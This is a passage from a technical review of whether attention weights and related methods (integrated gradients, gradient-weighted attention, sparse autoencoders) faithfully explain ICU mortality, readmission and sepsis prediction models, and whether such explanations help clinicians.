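Testing several rankings on the same trained model avoids confusing a good explanation with a good model. *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2023) did this with a transformer-based model that predicts death from the first 24 hours of a MIMIC-III stay. The model combines clinical notes, hourly chart data and 21 signals from the bedside monitor, and only 4,729 stays had all three. The researchers removed inputs in order of importance and tracked the model's predictions. On the monitor signals, ranking inputs by attention worked barely better than ordering them at random.

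Li and colleagues had expected trouble with raw attention, partly because it leaves out other parts of a transformer, such as the skip connections. These carry an item's representation past the attention layer unchanged, so an item with a tiny attention weight can still reach the next layer at full strength.

The data may also have contributed. The team sampled the monitor signals every three minutes, which gives 480 values per signal, and filled gaps with the last reading. If neighboring values are nearly the same, even a good ranking will be hard to tell from a random one.

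Yeo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They used the first 48 hours of 28,626 stays in MIMIC-III and 46,140 in MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays longer than a week. They tested five kinds of model:

- a transformer that sorts each value into one of several ranges;
- the same transformer, pretrained to forecast measurements over the next two hours;
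- HyMaTE, which combines a transformer with a newer type of sequence network called Mamba;
- STraTS, the model by Tipirneni and Reddy, with four transformer layers instead of the original two;
- BAT, which works on a grid and applies attention along both time and variables.

The table shows AOPC with nearest-value replacement, the paper's preferred rule, averaged over the three tasks and two datasets. Higher values are better. The paper does not report attention for BAT. The last column is the paper's own method, a sparse autoencoder.

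| Model | Random | Attention | Integrated gradients | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.002 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.086 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.076 |
| HyMaTE | 0.002 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.097 |
| STraTS | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.016 |
| BAT | 0.006 | – | 0.031 | 0.043 |

Attention beat a random ranking on all four models. It came close to integrated gradients on the plain transformer and HyMaTE. On the pretrained transformer and STraTS, it scored less than 40% of what integrated gradients scored on one and less than a quarter on the other.

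The averages include a few near-failures. When the pretrained transformer predicted long stays in MIMIC-III, attention scored 0.002 and random rankings 0.001. Replacing the 10% of measurements that received the most attention made the model slightly more confident in its original prediction. At the other extreme, attention did better than integrated gradients when the plain transformer (0.100 against 0.086) and HyMaTE (0.096 against 0.085) predicted death in MIMIC-III.

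The comparison between attention and integrated gradients depends on how the measurements are removed. Attention was behind on all four models when Yeo and colleagues replaced measurements with the population median, but moved ahead on three of them when they deleted the measurements outright.

### Keeping only the top tenth

Attention looks worse on some models when the test keeps the top-ranked measurements instead of removing them. The changes in prediction below are averaged over six results for each model, with only the top 10% of measurements keeping their values. A smaller change is better.

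| Model | Random | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.042 | 0.113 | 0.047 |
| HyMaTE | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.069 |
| STraTS | 0.066 | 0.107 | 0.023 |

For the pretrained transformer and STraTS, the tenth of measurements with the most attention was a worse basis for the prediction than a random tenth, on every task in both datasets. When the pretrained transformer predicted death in MIMIC-III, keeping only the top tenth by attention changed the prediction by 0.250, while keeping only a random tenth changed it by 0.051.

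Integrated gradients also did worse than random selection on three of the four models, so the problem is not unique to attention. A random tenth of the measurements is a fair sample of the patient's condition, whereas a ranking may select the most alarming measurements, or many readings of the same variable, and misrepresent that condition to the model. That would explain how a ranking can do well when its top measurements are removed and badly when only those measurements are kept. HyMaTE is the only model on which attention did better than both integrated gradients and random selection in both tests.

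Yeo and colleagues also tested the plain transformer they had trained to predict death in MIMIC-III on patients admitted from 2014 onwards in MIMIC-IV. The model was as accurate as before. Attention's AOPC barely changed, from 0.100 to 0.097, while that of integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. The patients came from the same hospital, so this shows only that the attention ranking performed about as well on later patients.

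### A method trained to find what matters

The sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the internal representations of a fixed model, and does not use attention weights as scores. It learns a dictionary of 1,280 patterns and must reconstruct the representations from a small number of them. Each pattern has up to four time windows and is mainly tied to about three variables. For example, one pattern combines three kidney measurements: blood urea, blood creatinine and urine creatinine.

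A separate selector then chooses the patterns that matter for each patient. Yeo and colleagues train it so that the chosen patterns alone reproduce the original prediction and removing them changes that prediction. Each measurement's score comes from the chosen patterns that cover it.

In the main test, this method did best on all five models except STraTS. Its lead did not always hold under other rules. With median replacement, integrated gradients beat it on every model except HyMaTE, where the two were practically tied. With deletion, attention beat it on HyMaTE (0.143 against 0.118).

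The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the selector's two training goals closely resemble the two removal tests, and attention weights are not trained for either. When Yeo and colleagues ranked patterns by how active they were, without the selector, AOPC on the plain transformer was 0.037, below attention's 0.053. But the selector explains only part of the result. For deaths in MIMIC-III, a selector trained directly on the model's representations scored 0.038, compared with 0.149 for one that used the dictionary.

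The time windows are meant to make the patterns readable, and they contribute little to faithfulness. Without them, the score for deaths in MIMIC-III was 0.145, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder with an adapted selector reached 0.155. Limiting each pattern to a few variables did matter, as the score fell to 0.061 without that limit.

### What separates the successes from the failures

One experiment suggests that the cause is the way each layer in STraTS averages its output with its input, which may make the representations of different measurements more alike. Yeo and colleagues replaced the averaging with the more usual design, which adds the two and then normalizes the result, and retrained the model to predict death in MIMIC-III.

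| Ranking | AOPC, original STraTS | AOPC, modified STraTS |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 0.048 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.015 | 0.044 |

A change unrelated to how the model calculates its attention weights made attention almost as faithful as integrated gradients. The likely reason is that when all the representations are similar, it hardly matters which of them gets the weight, as Mohankumar and colleagues found in recurrent networks. Yeo and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for the autoencoder's poor results on STraTS. Extending it to attention is conjecture, and the evidence is one retrained model on one task.

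The other models fit the idea. The autoencoder can work from any layer of a model, but it needs representations that still describe individual measurements, so its score on the last layer roughly indicates how much the model has mixed the measurements by then. For deaths in MIMIC-III, these scores rank the four models in the same order as the attention scores do.

| Model | Autoencoder on the last layer | Attention |
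|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| HyMaTE | 0.109 | 0.096 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| STraTS | 0.002 | 0.010 |

On the pretrained transformer, the autoencoder scored 0.029 on the last layer and 0.216 on the earliest layer tested. Yeo and colleagues suggest that pretraining moves information about individual measurements to earlier layers. If the attention weights they tested apply to the last layer, as seems likely, a high weight on the six o'clock lactate would fall on a representation that is no longer mainly about lactate. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because HyMaTE was also pretrained and its attention did well. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and Yeo and colleagues trained each from a single seed, so luck in training may account for some of the differences.

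RETAIN's result is harder to explain because the model applies its weights to unmixed inputs, yet its top and bottom halves were nearly equal. This may be partly because its weights depend on input order, and contribution scores omit an input's effect on the other weights. Redundancy in the data may also have hidden a difference in the retraining test. Removing measurements from the inputs of a trained RETAIN model, without retraining it, would help to distinguish these explanations.

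The prediction task seems to matter too. Three of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested had a much larger gap between the top and bottom halves on PhysioNet 2012 than on PhysioNet 2019, and GARLIC's accuracy also fell far more on the 2012 data when its variable weights were made equal. One guess is that the 2019 sepsis models rely more on which tests staff ordered, a clue present in either half of the data. Checking this would require keeping the record of every test but replacing the results.

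## Does combining attention with gradients give a better explanation?

An attention weight does not show how strongly the prediction responds to a measurement. In Serrano and Smith's tests, gradients usually ranked the importance of words better than attention weights did. Gradient-weighted attention combines the two by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In a clinical benchmark from March 2026, this method was about as faithful as integrated gradients and about 15 times faster, but the benchmark did not compare it with raw attention.

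### What the gradient adds

If a model computes the log-odds of sepsis as a weighted sum of a lactate term and a heart rate term, the gradient with respect to each weight is the term that weight multiplies.

| Measurement | Attention weight | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Heart rate | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |

Raw attention ranks lactate first by more than two to one, while the products rank heart rate first. The products sum to the log-odds, 0.95, which corresponds to a risk of 72%. If we hold the weights fixed, setting the heart rate term to zero lowers the log-odds by 0.60, and setting the lactate term to zero lowers them by 0.35, so the products give the right order for that test.

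In a model this simple, the products are the same as the contribution scores of I-STraTS. The gradient becomes useful when more layers follow the weighted sum, because then there is no fixed term to multiply the weight by. But it is only a local slope, so it can be close to zero for a measurement whose effect has leveled off. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the slope over many points between a reference input and the real one. Like contribution scores, gradient-weighted attention leaves out a measurement's effect on the weights of other measurements.

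### From one layer to a whole network

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, extended the product to networks with many heads and layers. For a model that uses only self-attention, the method has five steps:

1. Run the model on one patient and store the attention map A of every head in every layer. Row i of a map holds the weights that item i puts on all the items.
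2. Choose an output y, such as the log-odds of death, and work backwards through the network once to get the gradient ∇A = ∂y/∂A for every map.
3. In each layer, multiply each weight by its gradient, replace negative products with zero, and average over the heads: Ā = meanₕ max(0, ∇A ⊙ A).
4. Start with a table R in which each item is relevant only to itself (the identity matrix), and update it from the first layer to the last: R ← R + ĀR.
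5. Read the row of R for the position from which the model makes its prediction.

In step 4, the separate R term represents what the skip connections carry past each attention layer, and the product ĀR passes credit back through earlier layers. Suppose the prediction's row in the second layer has 0.4 for lactate and 0.1 for heart rate, and the first layer's only nonzero entry is 0.5, for what lactate's representation took from heart rate. Heart rate then scores 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from information that reached the prediction through lactate's position.

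This method has two versions. The earlier one, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), multiplies the gradient by a relevance score passed back through every layer, while the later one multiplies it by the attention weight. The clinical benchmark cites the earlier paper, but its text describes weighting the attention maps by their gradients, and the code in PyHealth, the open-source library that the benchmark uses, names and implements the later version.

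The choice of version probably matters little. Chefer and colleagues compared both versions on a transformer that classifies photographs. They removed patches of each image in order of importance and measured the area under the accuracy curve.

| Method | Least important patches first (higher is better) | Most important patches first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer only | 45.55 | 23.99 |
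| Attention rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (2021) | 54.61 | 17.32 |
| Earlier version (2020) | 54.16 | 17.03 |

Gradient-weighted attention clearly beat raw attention on photographs, but most of the gain came from including the earlier layers. Attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of all layers without gradients, achieved 83% of the improvement in one test and 59% in the other. A clinical model with a single attention layer has no earlier layers to include, so it cannot gain in this way. Rollout was a poor substitute, however, when Chefer and colleagues used the maps to outline objects in photographs. Its average precision was 0.1, compared with 5.6 for raw attention and 13.1 for their method.

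### Six methods on three hospital tasks

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used MIMIC-IV to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The datasets had 137,778 to 220,853 samples. The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results with the time between them, so the findings may not apply to frequently measured vital signs.

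For each task they trained three models: StageNet, a recurrent network designed to follow the stages of a disease, a Transformer, and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer. They then compared six explanation methods and a random ranking on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples. Besides gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients, the methods were:

- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered copies of a record;
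- Kernel SHAP, which estimates the average effect of adding an input to different subsets of the others;
- DeepLIFT, which compares the activity in each layer with the activity for a reference input;
- GIM, which adjusts the gradients for effects such as the softmax's redistribution of weight.

Fan and colleagues scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). The earlier example, with comprehensiveness of 0.30 and sufficiency of 0.06, would score 0.28. Near those values, a change in comprehensiveness affects the score about three times as much as an equal change in sufficiency.

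The table shows in how many combinations of model and task each of the two best methods scored higher than its competitor. Gradient-weighted attention has only six combinations because StageNet has no attention layer.

| Competitor | Gradient-weighted attention won | Integrated gradients won |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 6 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 5 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
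| LIME | 5 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 of 6 | – |

Gradient-weighted attention beat integrated gradients in four of six comparisons, which is weak evidence that it is more faithful and better evidence that the two are roughly comparable. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, gradient-weighted attention would still win at least four 34% of the time. The comparisons also share a dataset and two model designs, which weakens the evidence further. LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than the random ranking in three of nine combinations, and GIM did worse in two.

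Fan and colleagues suggest that gradient-weighted attention did worst on the Transformer's length-of-stay predictions because that model was poorly trained. Its accuracy was 24%, compared with 59% for StageNet. But a faithful method should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one, so poor training doesn't fully excuse the result.

They conclude that attention is an efficient and faithful tool "when leveraged properly". The benchmark supports this for attention combined with gradients, but not for raw attention, including the heatmaps in DeepSOFA. The gradients might account for most of the combination's performance. Testing raw attention and gradients separately on the same models would settle this. *PyHealth 2.0* (2026), the library's paper, lists only one attention-based method, but the library now also includes attention rollout, labeled as the standard baseline for such methods.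 Because StageAttn has a single attention layer, testing rollout on it would come close to testing raw attention.

### How the scoring could favor one method

PyHealth's current code, which may differ from the version used in the benchmark, gives each visit or time step one gradient-weighted score and copies it to every entry recorded there. Lactate and creatinine from the same blood sample therefore get the same score, so the result is no more specific than DeepSOFA's heatmap.

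These ties also affect the removal test, because PyHealth removes every entry tied at the cutoff. Suppose a record has 200 entries, 30 of them from the visit with the highest score. A test meant to remove the top 1% would remove all 30 with gradient-weighted attention, but only two with a method that scores every entry differently. Removing more entries will usually change the prediction more, which raises comprehensiveness. Keeping 30 entries instead of two will usually improve sufficiency too. If the benchmark handled ties this way, some of the differences between the six methods reflect the number of entries removed.

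In StageAttn, the latest visit has a further advantage because the model predicts from the last time step, and the identity matrix in step 4 adds 1 to that step's own score. Another visit can outrank it only if its gradient-weighted attention is larger by more than 1. Since this favors the most recent data for every patient, a comparison with a recency ranking is especially important. An ordinary transformer with a special position for the prediction doesn't have this problem, because the extra 1 goes to that position and not to any measurement.

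The results also depend on which patients are included. When PyHealth evaluates yes-or-no predictions, it leaves out patients whose predicted risk is below 50% by default. Fan and colleagues do not state whether they kept this setting. If the same threshold applies to the accuracy and F1 for ketoacidosis, those scores imply that the two models with attention predicted a risk above 50% for at most about four samples in 1,000. With the default setting, two of the six comparisons could therefore rest on a handful of patients each.

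### Hours of computing

Fan and colleagues estimated how long it would take to explain all 137,778 predictions of death. The table's figures for the last two methods are based on their statements that integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME (taken here as 36% less time) and that gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

| Method | All 137,778 patients | One patient |
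|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 300 hours | 7.8 seconds |
| LIME | 64 hours | 1.7 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | about 41 hours | about 1.1 seconds |
| Gradient-weighted attention | about 3 hours | about 0.07 seconds |

Gradient-weighted attention needs one forward and one backward pass through the model. Integrated gradients is slower because it needs a gradient at each of 50 points along its path. LIME and Kernel SHAP use no gradients, but they run the model on many altered copies of each record.

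The difference between 0.07 seconds and one second hardly matters to a doctor looking at a single alarm, but it matters more when a model updates its prediction every five minutes, as in Yadav and Subbian's study. At the speeds in the table, explaining a week of predictions for one patient would take about two minutes with gradient-weighted attention, 36 minutes with integrated gradients and over four hours with Kernel SHAP. Spending 41 hours on a single audit of a hospital's records is inconvenient but feasible, especially since the work can be divided among several machines.

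### The accuracy of StageNet with attention

Integrated gradients works on StageNet without modification, but gradient-weighted attention requires adding an attention layer. Fan and colleagues write that this does not harm predictive performance, though their results are less clear.

| Task | Measure | StageNet | StageAttn | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | AUPRC | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.613 |
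| | AUROC | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| | F1 | 0.619 | 0.610 | 0.527 |
| Ketoacidosis | AUPRC | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.108 |
| | AUROC | 0.860 | 0.845 | 0.840 |
| | F1 | 0.168 | 0.057 | 0.094 |
| Length of stay | Accuracy | 0.586 | 0.582 | 0.243 |

In predicting death, the added layer raised AUPRC by 0.9 points but lowered AUROC by 1.4 points. The fall in AUROC means that, among pairs of one survivor and one patient who died, the share in which the survivor was ranked as higher risk rose by about a third, from 4.2% to 5.6%. AUPRC depends more on the patients ranked near the top, which may be why it did not fall too.

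For ketoacidosis, F1 fell by two thirds. Together with the accuracy figures (99.51% and 99.63%), this implies that StageNet correctly flagged about five cases per 10,000 samples and StageAttn about one. AUPRC was almost the same, so the loss may come mostly from more of StageAttn's predicted risks falling below the threshold. A lower threshold might recover many of the missed cases, but this is untested. With the existing threshold, a hospital using StageAttn would get fewer correct warnings than one using StageNet.

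The table gives a single value for each result and doesn't show how much it varies between training runs. Both these differences and the apparent similarity of the two models on length of stay could be due to chance. As with α in Rosnati and Fortuin's sepsis model, showing that the layer doesn't reduce accuracy would take repeated runs and a margin chosen in advance.

### What an optional layer can explain

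An attention layer can reduce the computation needed to explain a model's predictions without making those predictions more accurate. In StageAttn, the layer provides a map of links between time steps that a developer can combine with gradients in a single backward pass. The saving depends only on whether the map is a good guide to the inputs the model uses, not on whether the model needs the layer to predict accurately.

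If the model depends little on the attention layer, the map may cover only a small part of the calculation. In PyHealth's version of StageAttn, the attention layer comes after the recurrent network, and a skip connection carries each hidden state around it. The hidden state already summarizes the earlier visits, so the model could make nearly the same prediction with almost nothing passing through the attention layer. The gradients with respect to the attention weights would then be tiny. This is lost when the visits are only ranked, because the order is the same whether their scores are 0.5 and 0.3 or 0.0005 and 0.0003.

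The map also leaves out some of what passes through the attention layer. By default, a convolution after this layer combines its outputs for the last ten time steps, but PyHealth reads only the row for the last step. If a test from March influenced the prediction through the attention of the second-to-last visit, the explanation would miss it. The weights also apply to hidden states, as DeepSOFA's do.

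StageAttn's explanations beat a random ranking on all three tasks, so the map probably carries some information about the model's inputs. It would also be useful to switch off the attention layer's output in the trained model, leaving the skip connection in place, and measure how much each patient's prediction changes. If the predictions hardly change, integrated gradients would be the safer choice despite taking longer, because it follows every route from the inputs to the prediction.

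### Evidence against the prediction

Chefer and colleagues drop negative products because methods such as rollout can combine evidence for and against a prediction without distinguishing them. For a photograph of a dog, removing the evidence for other animals makes the map easier to read. But a doctor deciding whether to act on a sepsis alarm may need to see the evidence both for and against sepsis.

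If a normal lactate lowered the predicted risk, the product of its attention weight and gradient would be negative, and the method would replace it with zero. A measurement that the model ignored would also get zero. RETAIN's contribution scores can be negative, so they distinguish these cases.

Setting negative products to zero before averaging over the heads can also give a positive score to an input with no net effect. Suppose one head's product for heart rate is +0.4 and another's is −0.4. Their effects cancel, but the method averages 0.4 and 0 and gives heart rate a score of 0.2.

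The problem is greatest for patients with a low predicted risk. A model for a yes-or-no outcome usually has a single output, the log-odds of the outcome, and PyHealth's option to explain a different class has no effect on such a model. If the predicted risk of death is 5%, the scores show what raised the risk but not what kept it low.

Discarding the negative products barely lowers a method's comprehensiveness score, because the score measures how well the method finds inputs that support the predicted class. The negative products would be easy to recover, since the same two runs through the model produce them. Developers could show them in a separate map and test it by checking whether removing its top-ranked measurements raises the predicted risk.

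## Do explanations that look right help clinicians?

Calling an attention heatmap a good explanation can mean that it matches medical knowledge, reflects how the model reached its prediction, or helps doctors make better decisions. Changing the weights or removing measurements tests only whether the heatmap reflects the model. Papers on clinical models more often offer evidence that their heatmaps match medical knowledge, and they rarely measure whether the heatmaps improve doctors' decisions.

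### Agreement with organ-failure scores

Yeo and colleagues scored how well explanations match medical knowledge, which is usually a matter of opinion. They used SOFA, the bedside score of organ failure, to mark which of a patient's measurements were clinically severe, then checked whether each explanation method ranked those measurements above the rest. The table gives the AUROC (here the share of pairs in which the more severe measurement ranked higher), averaged over three prediction tasks and two datasets. The WinIT method removes a variable's readings over a window of time and tracks how the prediction changes.

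| Model | Random | Attention | Integrated gradients | WinIT | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.502 | 0.570 | 0.545 | 0.578 | 0.593 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.502 | 0.539 | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.589 |
| HyMaTE | 0.502 | 0.554 | 0.596 | 0.611 | 0.614 |
| STraTS | 0.502 | 0.551 | 0.577 | 0.621 | 0.536 |

Raw attention did only a little better than chance on average, and its scores varied widely. When the pretrained transformer predicted death, attention scored 0.47 in MIMIC-III, slightly worse than chance, and 0.62 in MIMIC-IV, although both datasets come from the same hospital.

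The methods that agreed best with SOFA were often not the most faithful. On all four models in the table, WinIT agreed with SOFA better than integrated gradients did, but removing WinIT's top-ranked measurements changed the predictions less. For deaths in MIMIC-III, attention agreed with SOFA about equally well in the plain transformer (0.615) and in STraTS (0.610), but its faithfulness score was 0.100 in the transformer and 0.010 in STraTS. A doctor who judged the two models' heatmaps by how well they marked failing organs would have found them about equally good.

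A low agreement score does not prove an explanation wrong, either. If a model predicts survival because a patient's lactate is normal, a faithful explanation would highlight the normal lactate, which would lower its score. Two of the three tasks were predicting readmission and long stays, which may depend on much besides organ failure. Yeo and colleagues call the SOFA labels a coarse proxy that treats each organ separately.

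### Normal values with high importance

Wang and colleagues illustrate GARLIC with four patients, choosing only patients whose outcomes it had predicted correctly. One is the sepsis patient whose importance scores peaked as several measurements worsened together. In two others, the importance scores emphasized values on a consciousness scale that were above 8 and rising for a patient who survived, and below 8 and falling for a patient who died. These patterns look sensible, but the examples cannot show how the heatmaps look when the model is wrong, which is when a doctor would most need a warning.

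Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GARLIC sometimes gives high importance to stable, normal measurements. For a patient without sepsis, it highlighted heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and breathing rate around hour 21, and they could not tell why those readings scored higher than similar ones at other hours. They suggest the scores may be noisy, or the model may use correlations with no clear clinical meaning. They also defend the result, arguing that stable readings are evidence against sepsis.

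That defense is reasonable for this patient, but it could justify almost any heatmap, because a high score on an abnormal reading can be taken as evidence of danger and a high score on a normal reading as reassurance. GARLIC's scores are unsigned, so a doctor cannot check whether a reading raised or lowered the predicted risk.

The paper's color maps also make the scores look more meaningful. The paper rescales the colors separately for each variable, so every variable has a peak somewhere, even if the model hardly used it. It also omits the step that moves credit from filled-in values to actual measurements, so the maps do not show the method's complete scores.

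Among other improvements, the team proposes penalizing the model during training for giving high importance to normal values. This would make the heatmaps look more sensible whether or not the model stopped relying on those values. Pruthi and colleagues used a similar penalty to hide a model's reliance on gender.

Wang and colleagues also asked five language models whether 16 of the links that GARLIC had learned between variables were medically plausible. Of the 80 verdicts, 64 were "reasonable" and two were "unreasonable". But the team told the models to accept any direct, indirect or partial mechanism, and in a critically ill patient almost any two measurements have some indirect connection. The team also didn't test random or reversed links for comparison, and these might have passed just as easily. They say the check does not replace validation by doctors.

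### A story for any profile

In *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment*, Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026) predict whether a patient will return to intensive care within 30 days. They use 20,000 stays from MIMIC-III, with diagnoses, notes, information about how busy the hospital was, and eight vital signs from the first 48 hours. In one version of the model, a transformer gives each of the 48 hours an attention weight. Zhang and colleagues divide the hours into three phases and give each a clinical name.

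| Hours | Name in the paper | Share of attention | Share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | acute resuscitation | 37.9% | 25% |
| 12–36 | continuous monitoring | 42.3% | 50% |
| 36–48 | pre-discharge tapering | 19.7% | 25% |

They conclude that the first two phases "dominate reasoning" and that the model assesses how hard it was to stabilize the patient, not how calm the patient seemed before discharge. But the middle phase has the largest share of attention only because it is twice as long as each of the others. Per hour, it gets less attention than it would with equal weights.

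The three shares add up to about 100%, but the original weights on the 48 hours do not. The paper lists the ten highest weights, which add up to 0.237, and none of the other 38 can be larger than the tenth, 0.0136. All 48 hours therefore hold at most 0.75 of the attention. The rest, at least a quarter, probably falls on the special position from which the model makes its prediction. The paper's percentages must leave it out, but this does not affect the comparison between hours.

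Nearly all of the difference from equal weights comes from the first three hours. Their weights are 0.081, 0.035 and 0.020, while the other seven listed weights lie between 0.0136 and 0.0165. If we drop the first three hours and rescale the rest, the three phases get about 23%, 53% and 24% of the attention, compared with 20%, 53% and 27% under equal weights. The data support a much simpler description than the paper's: the model gives extra weight to the first hours after admission and nearly equal weight to the rest of the two days.

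The clinical names do not come from the weights, and a different result would have been just as easy to explain. The list labels hour 7 "morning clinical review", but the hours are counted from admission, and patients arrive at all times of day. It labels hours 36 to 48 "pre-discharge", but the median stay was about 52 hours and many patients stayed much longer.

| Attention in the three phases | A story that would fit |
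|---|---|
| 38%, 42%, 20% (reported) | The severity of the first crisis determines the long-term risk |
| 25%, 50%, 25% (equal) | The model considers the whole course of the illness |
| 20%, 42%, 38% (reversed) | The latest readings show whether the patient is ready to leave |

If an explanation could have fit any of the three results, the result that occurred doesn't support it. Zhang and colleagues could have tested their explanation by replacing the vital signs from the first three hours with typical values and checking whether the predictions changed more than when they did the same for three later hours.

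The profile also covers data that contributed little to accuracy. In another version of the model, which uses a recurrent network, leaving out the vital signs lowered AUROC only from 0.825 to 0.823, though it changed individual patients' predicted risk by 0.10 on average. Even a perfect account of the 48 hours would leave out the diagnoses and transfers that supply most of the model's accuracy.

Language models make such stories even easier to produce. Yeo and colleagues used one to explain individual predictions, based either on the top-ranked measurements or on the patterns their sparse autoencoder had found. Four clinicians compared the autoencoder version with one based on integrated gradients. They preferred the reasoning in the autoencoder version but saw almost no difference in faithfulness. Most of the autoencoder's advantage disappeared when the team removed the medical labels from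 the patterns. The team warns that a language model has learned enough medicine to write a fluent explanation from any source, so a fluent explanation does not guarantee an accurate account of how the predictive model reached its prediction.

### Ratings and decisions

Zhang and colleagues describe a 68-year-old patient whose vital signs looked stable. Their system raised an alert, an intensive-care doctor kept the patient for another 24 hours, and the patient avoided readmission. The case can only be an illustration, because the study used old records and the paper lists a trial run in a hospital as a future step.

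Zhao, Hu and Fang (2026), in *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*, had 12 rehabilitation specialists rate 100 attention maps from a model for patients with rare diseases. The model's inputs include vital signs, laboratory tests, scans and notes. On a scale of 1 to 5, the maps averaged 4.01 for consistency with medical knowledge but only 3.54 for usefulness in deciding what to do. Their potential to mislead scored 2.31, and the specialists flagged it as a concern in about 24% of the ratings. They also noticed that some maps emphasized features for no clear clinical reason.

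These ratings measure plausibility. The specialists did not make decisions with and without the maps, and they did not rate shuffled maps for comparison, which might have scored nearly as well. Zhao and colleagues warn that attention may not show what influenced a prediction, but later write that their weights "offer transparent rationale for its predictions". An average rating of 4.01 for matching medical knowledge cannot justify that claim.

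Controlled experiments are less encouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came with heatmaps over the X-ray, and some came from deliberately biased models, such as one that favored pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

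| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss caused by the biased models, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. If they helped clinicians recognize bad reasoning, they should have undone much of that loss. The result is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with heatmaps reliably protecting patients from a biased model.

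In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues studied decisions closer to the subject of sepsis models. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two treatments for patients presented on a computer. An AI suggestion strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation did not increase its influence. How useful the doctors found the explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions. This is a good reason not to treat ratings like those in Zhao and colleagues' study as a substitute for measuring decisions.

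A newer experiment found that explanations can make doctors follow advice more closely. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, asked 63 doctors about ordering blood before surgery. They measured how far each doctor moved towards the AI's advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average was 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with a chart of each input's contribution, and 0.73 with the chart and a written clinical explanation. Following advice more closely helps patients only when the advice is right, so an explanation that is equally persuasive when the model is wrong would do harm.

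None of these three experiments tested attention weights over vital signs. The question also remains open in the operating room, where models use continuous monitoring too. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) searched the literature up to March 2026 and found no prospective trial comparing the effects of AI with explanations and AI alone on surgical outcomes.

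A useful experiment on attention would give doctors a sepsis prediction alone, the same prediction with its real heatmap, or the same prediction with a heatmap from another patient. Some of the predictions would have to be wrong. If the real heatmap worked no better than the other patient's, any benefit would come from showing a heatmap rather than from the information in it. The main result should be how often doctors accept correct alarms and reject false ones, because doctors who trusted the model blindly would score highest on average agreement with it.

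### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that existing explanation methods cannot justify individual decisions. A heatmap can show which part of an image a model used, but people have to guess which feature in that part mattered, and they tend to assume it was the one they would have used themselves. A highlighted part of an X-ray may contain both a shadow in the lung and an irrelevant detail. The highlighted six o'clock lactate is ambiguous in the same way.

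They instead recommend thorough validation within and across hospitals, and warn against requiring explanations before a model is used. Medicine already relies on tools that few users could explain. Wang, Song and Wang mention pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, and general anesthetics, whose mechanism doctors understood poorly when they began to use them. Doctors trust such tools because of evidence that they work.

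The anesthesiology review nevertheless argues that explanations might help doctors oversee a model, aim a treatment at a specific cause and account for their decisions afterwards, though it concedes that the benefit to patients is unproven. Regulators increasingly expect explanations too, but a legal requirement does not make an explanation faithful. The EU's AI Act classes medical decision support as high-risk and requires transparency, although those duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

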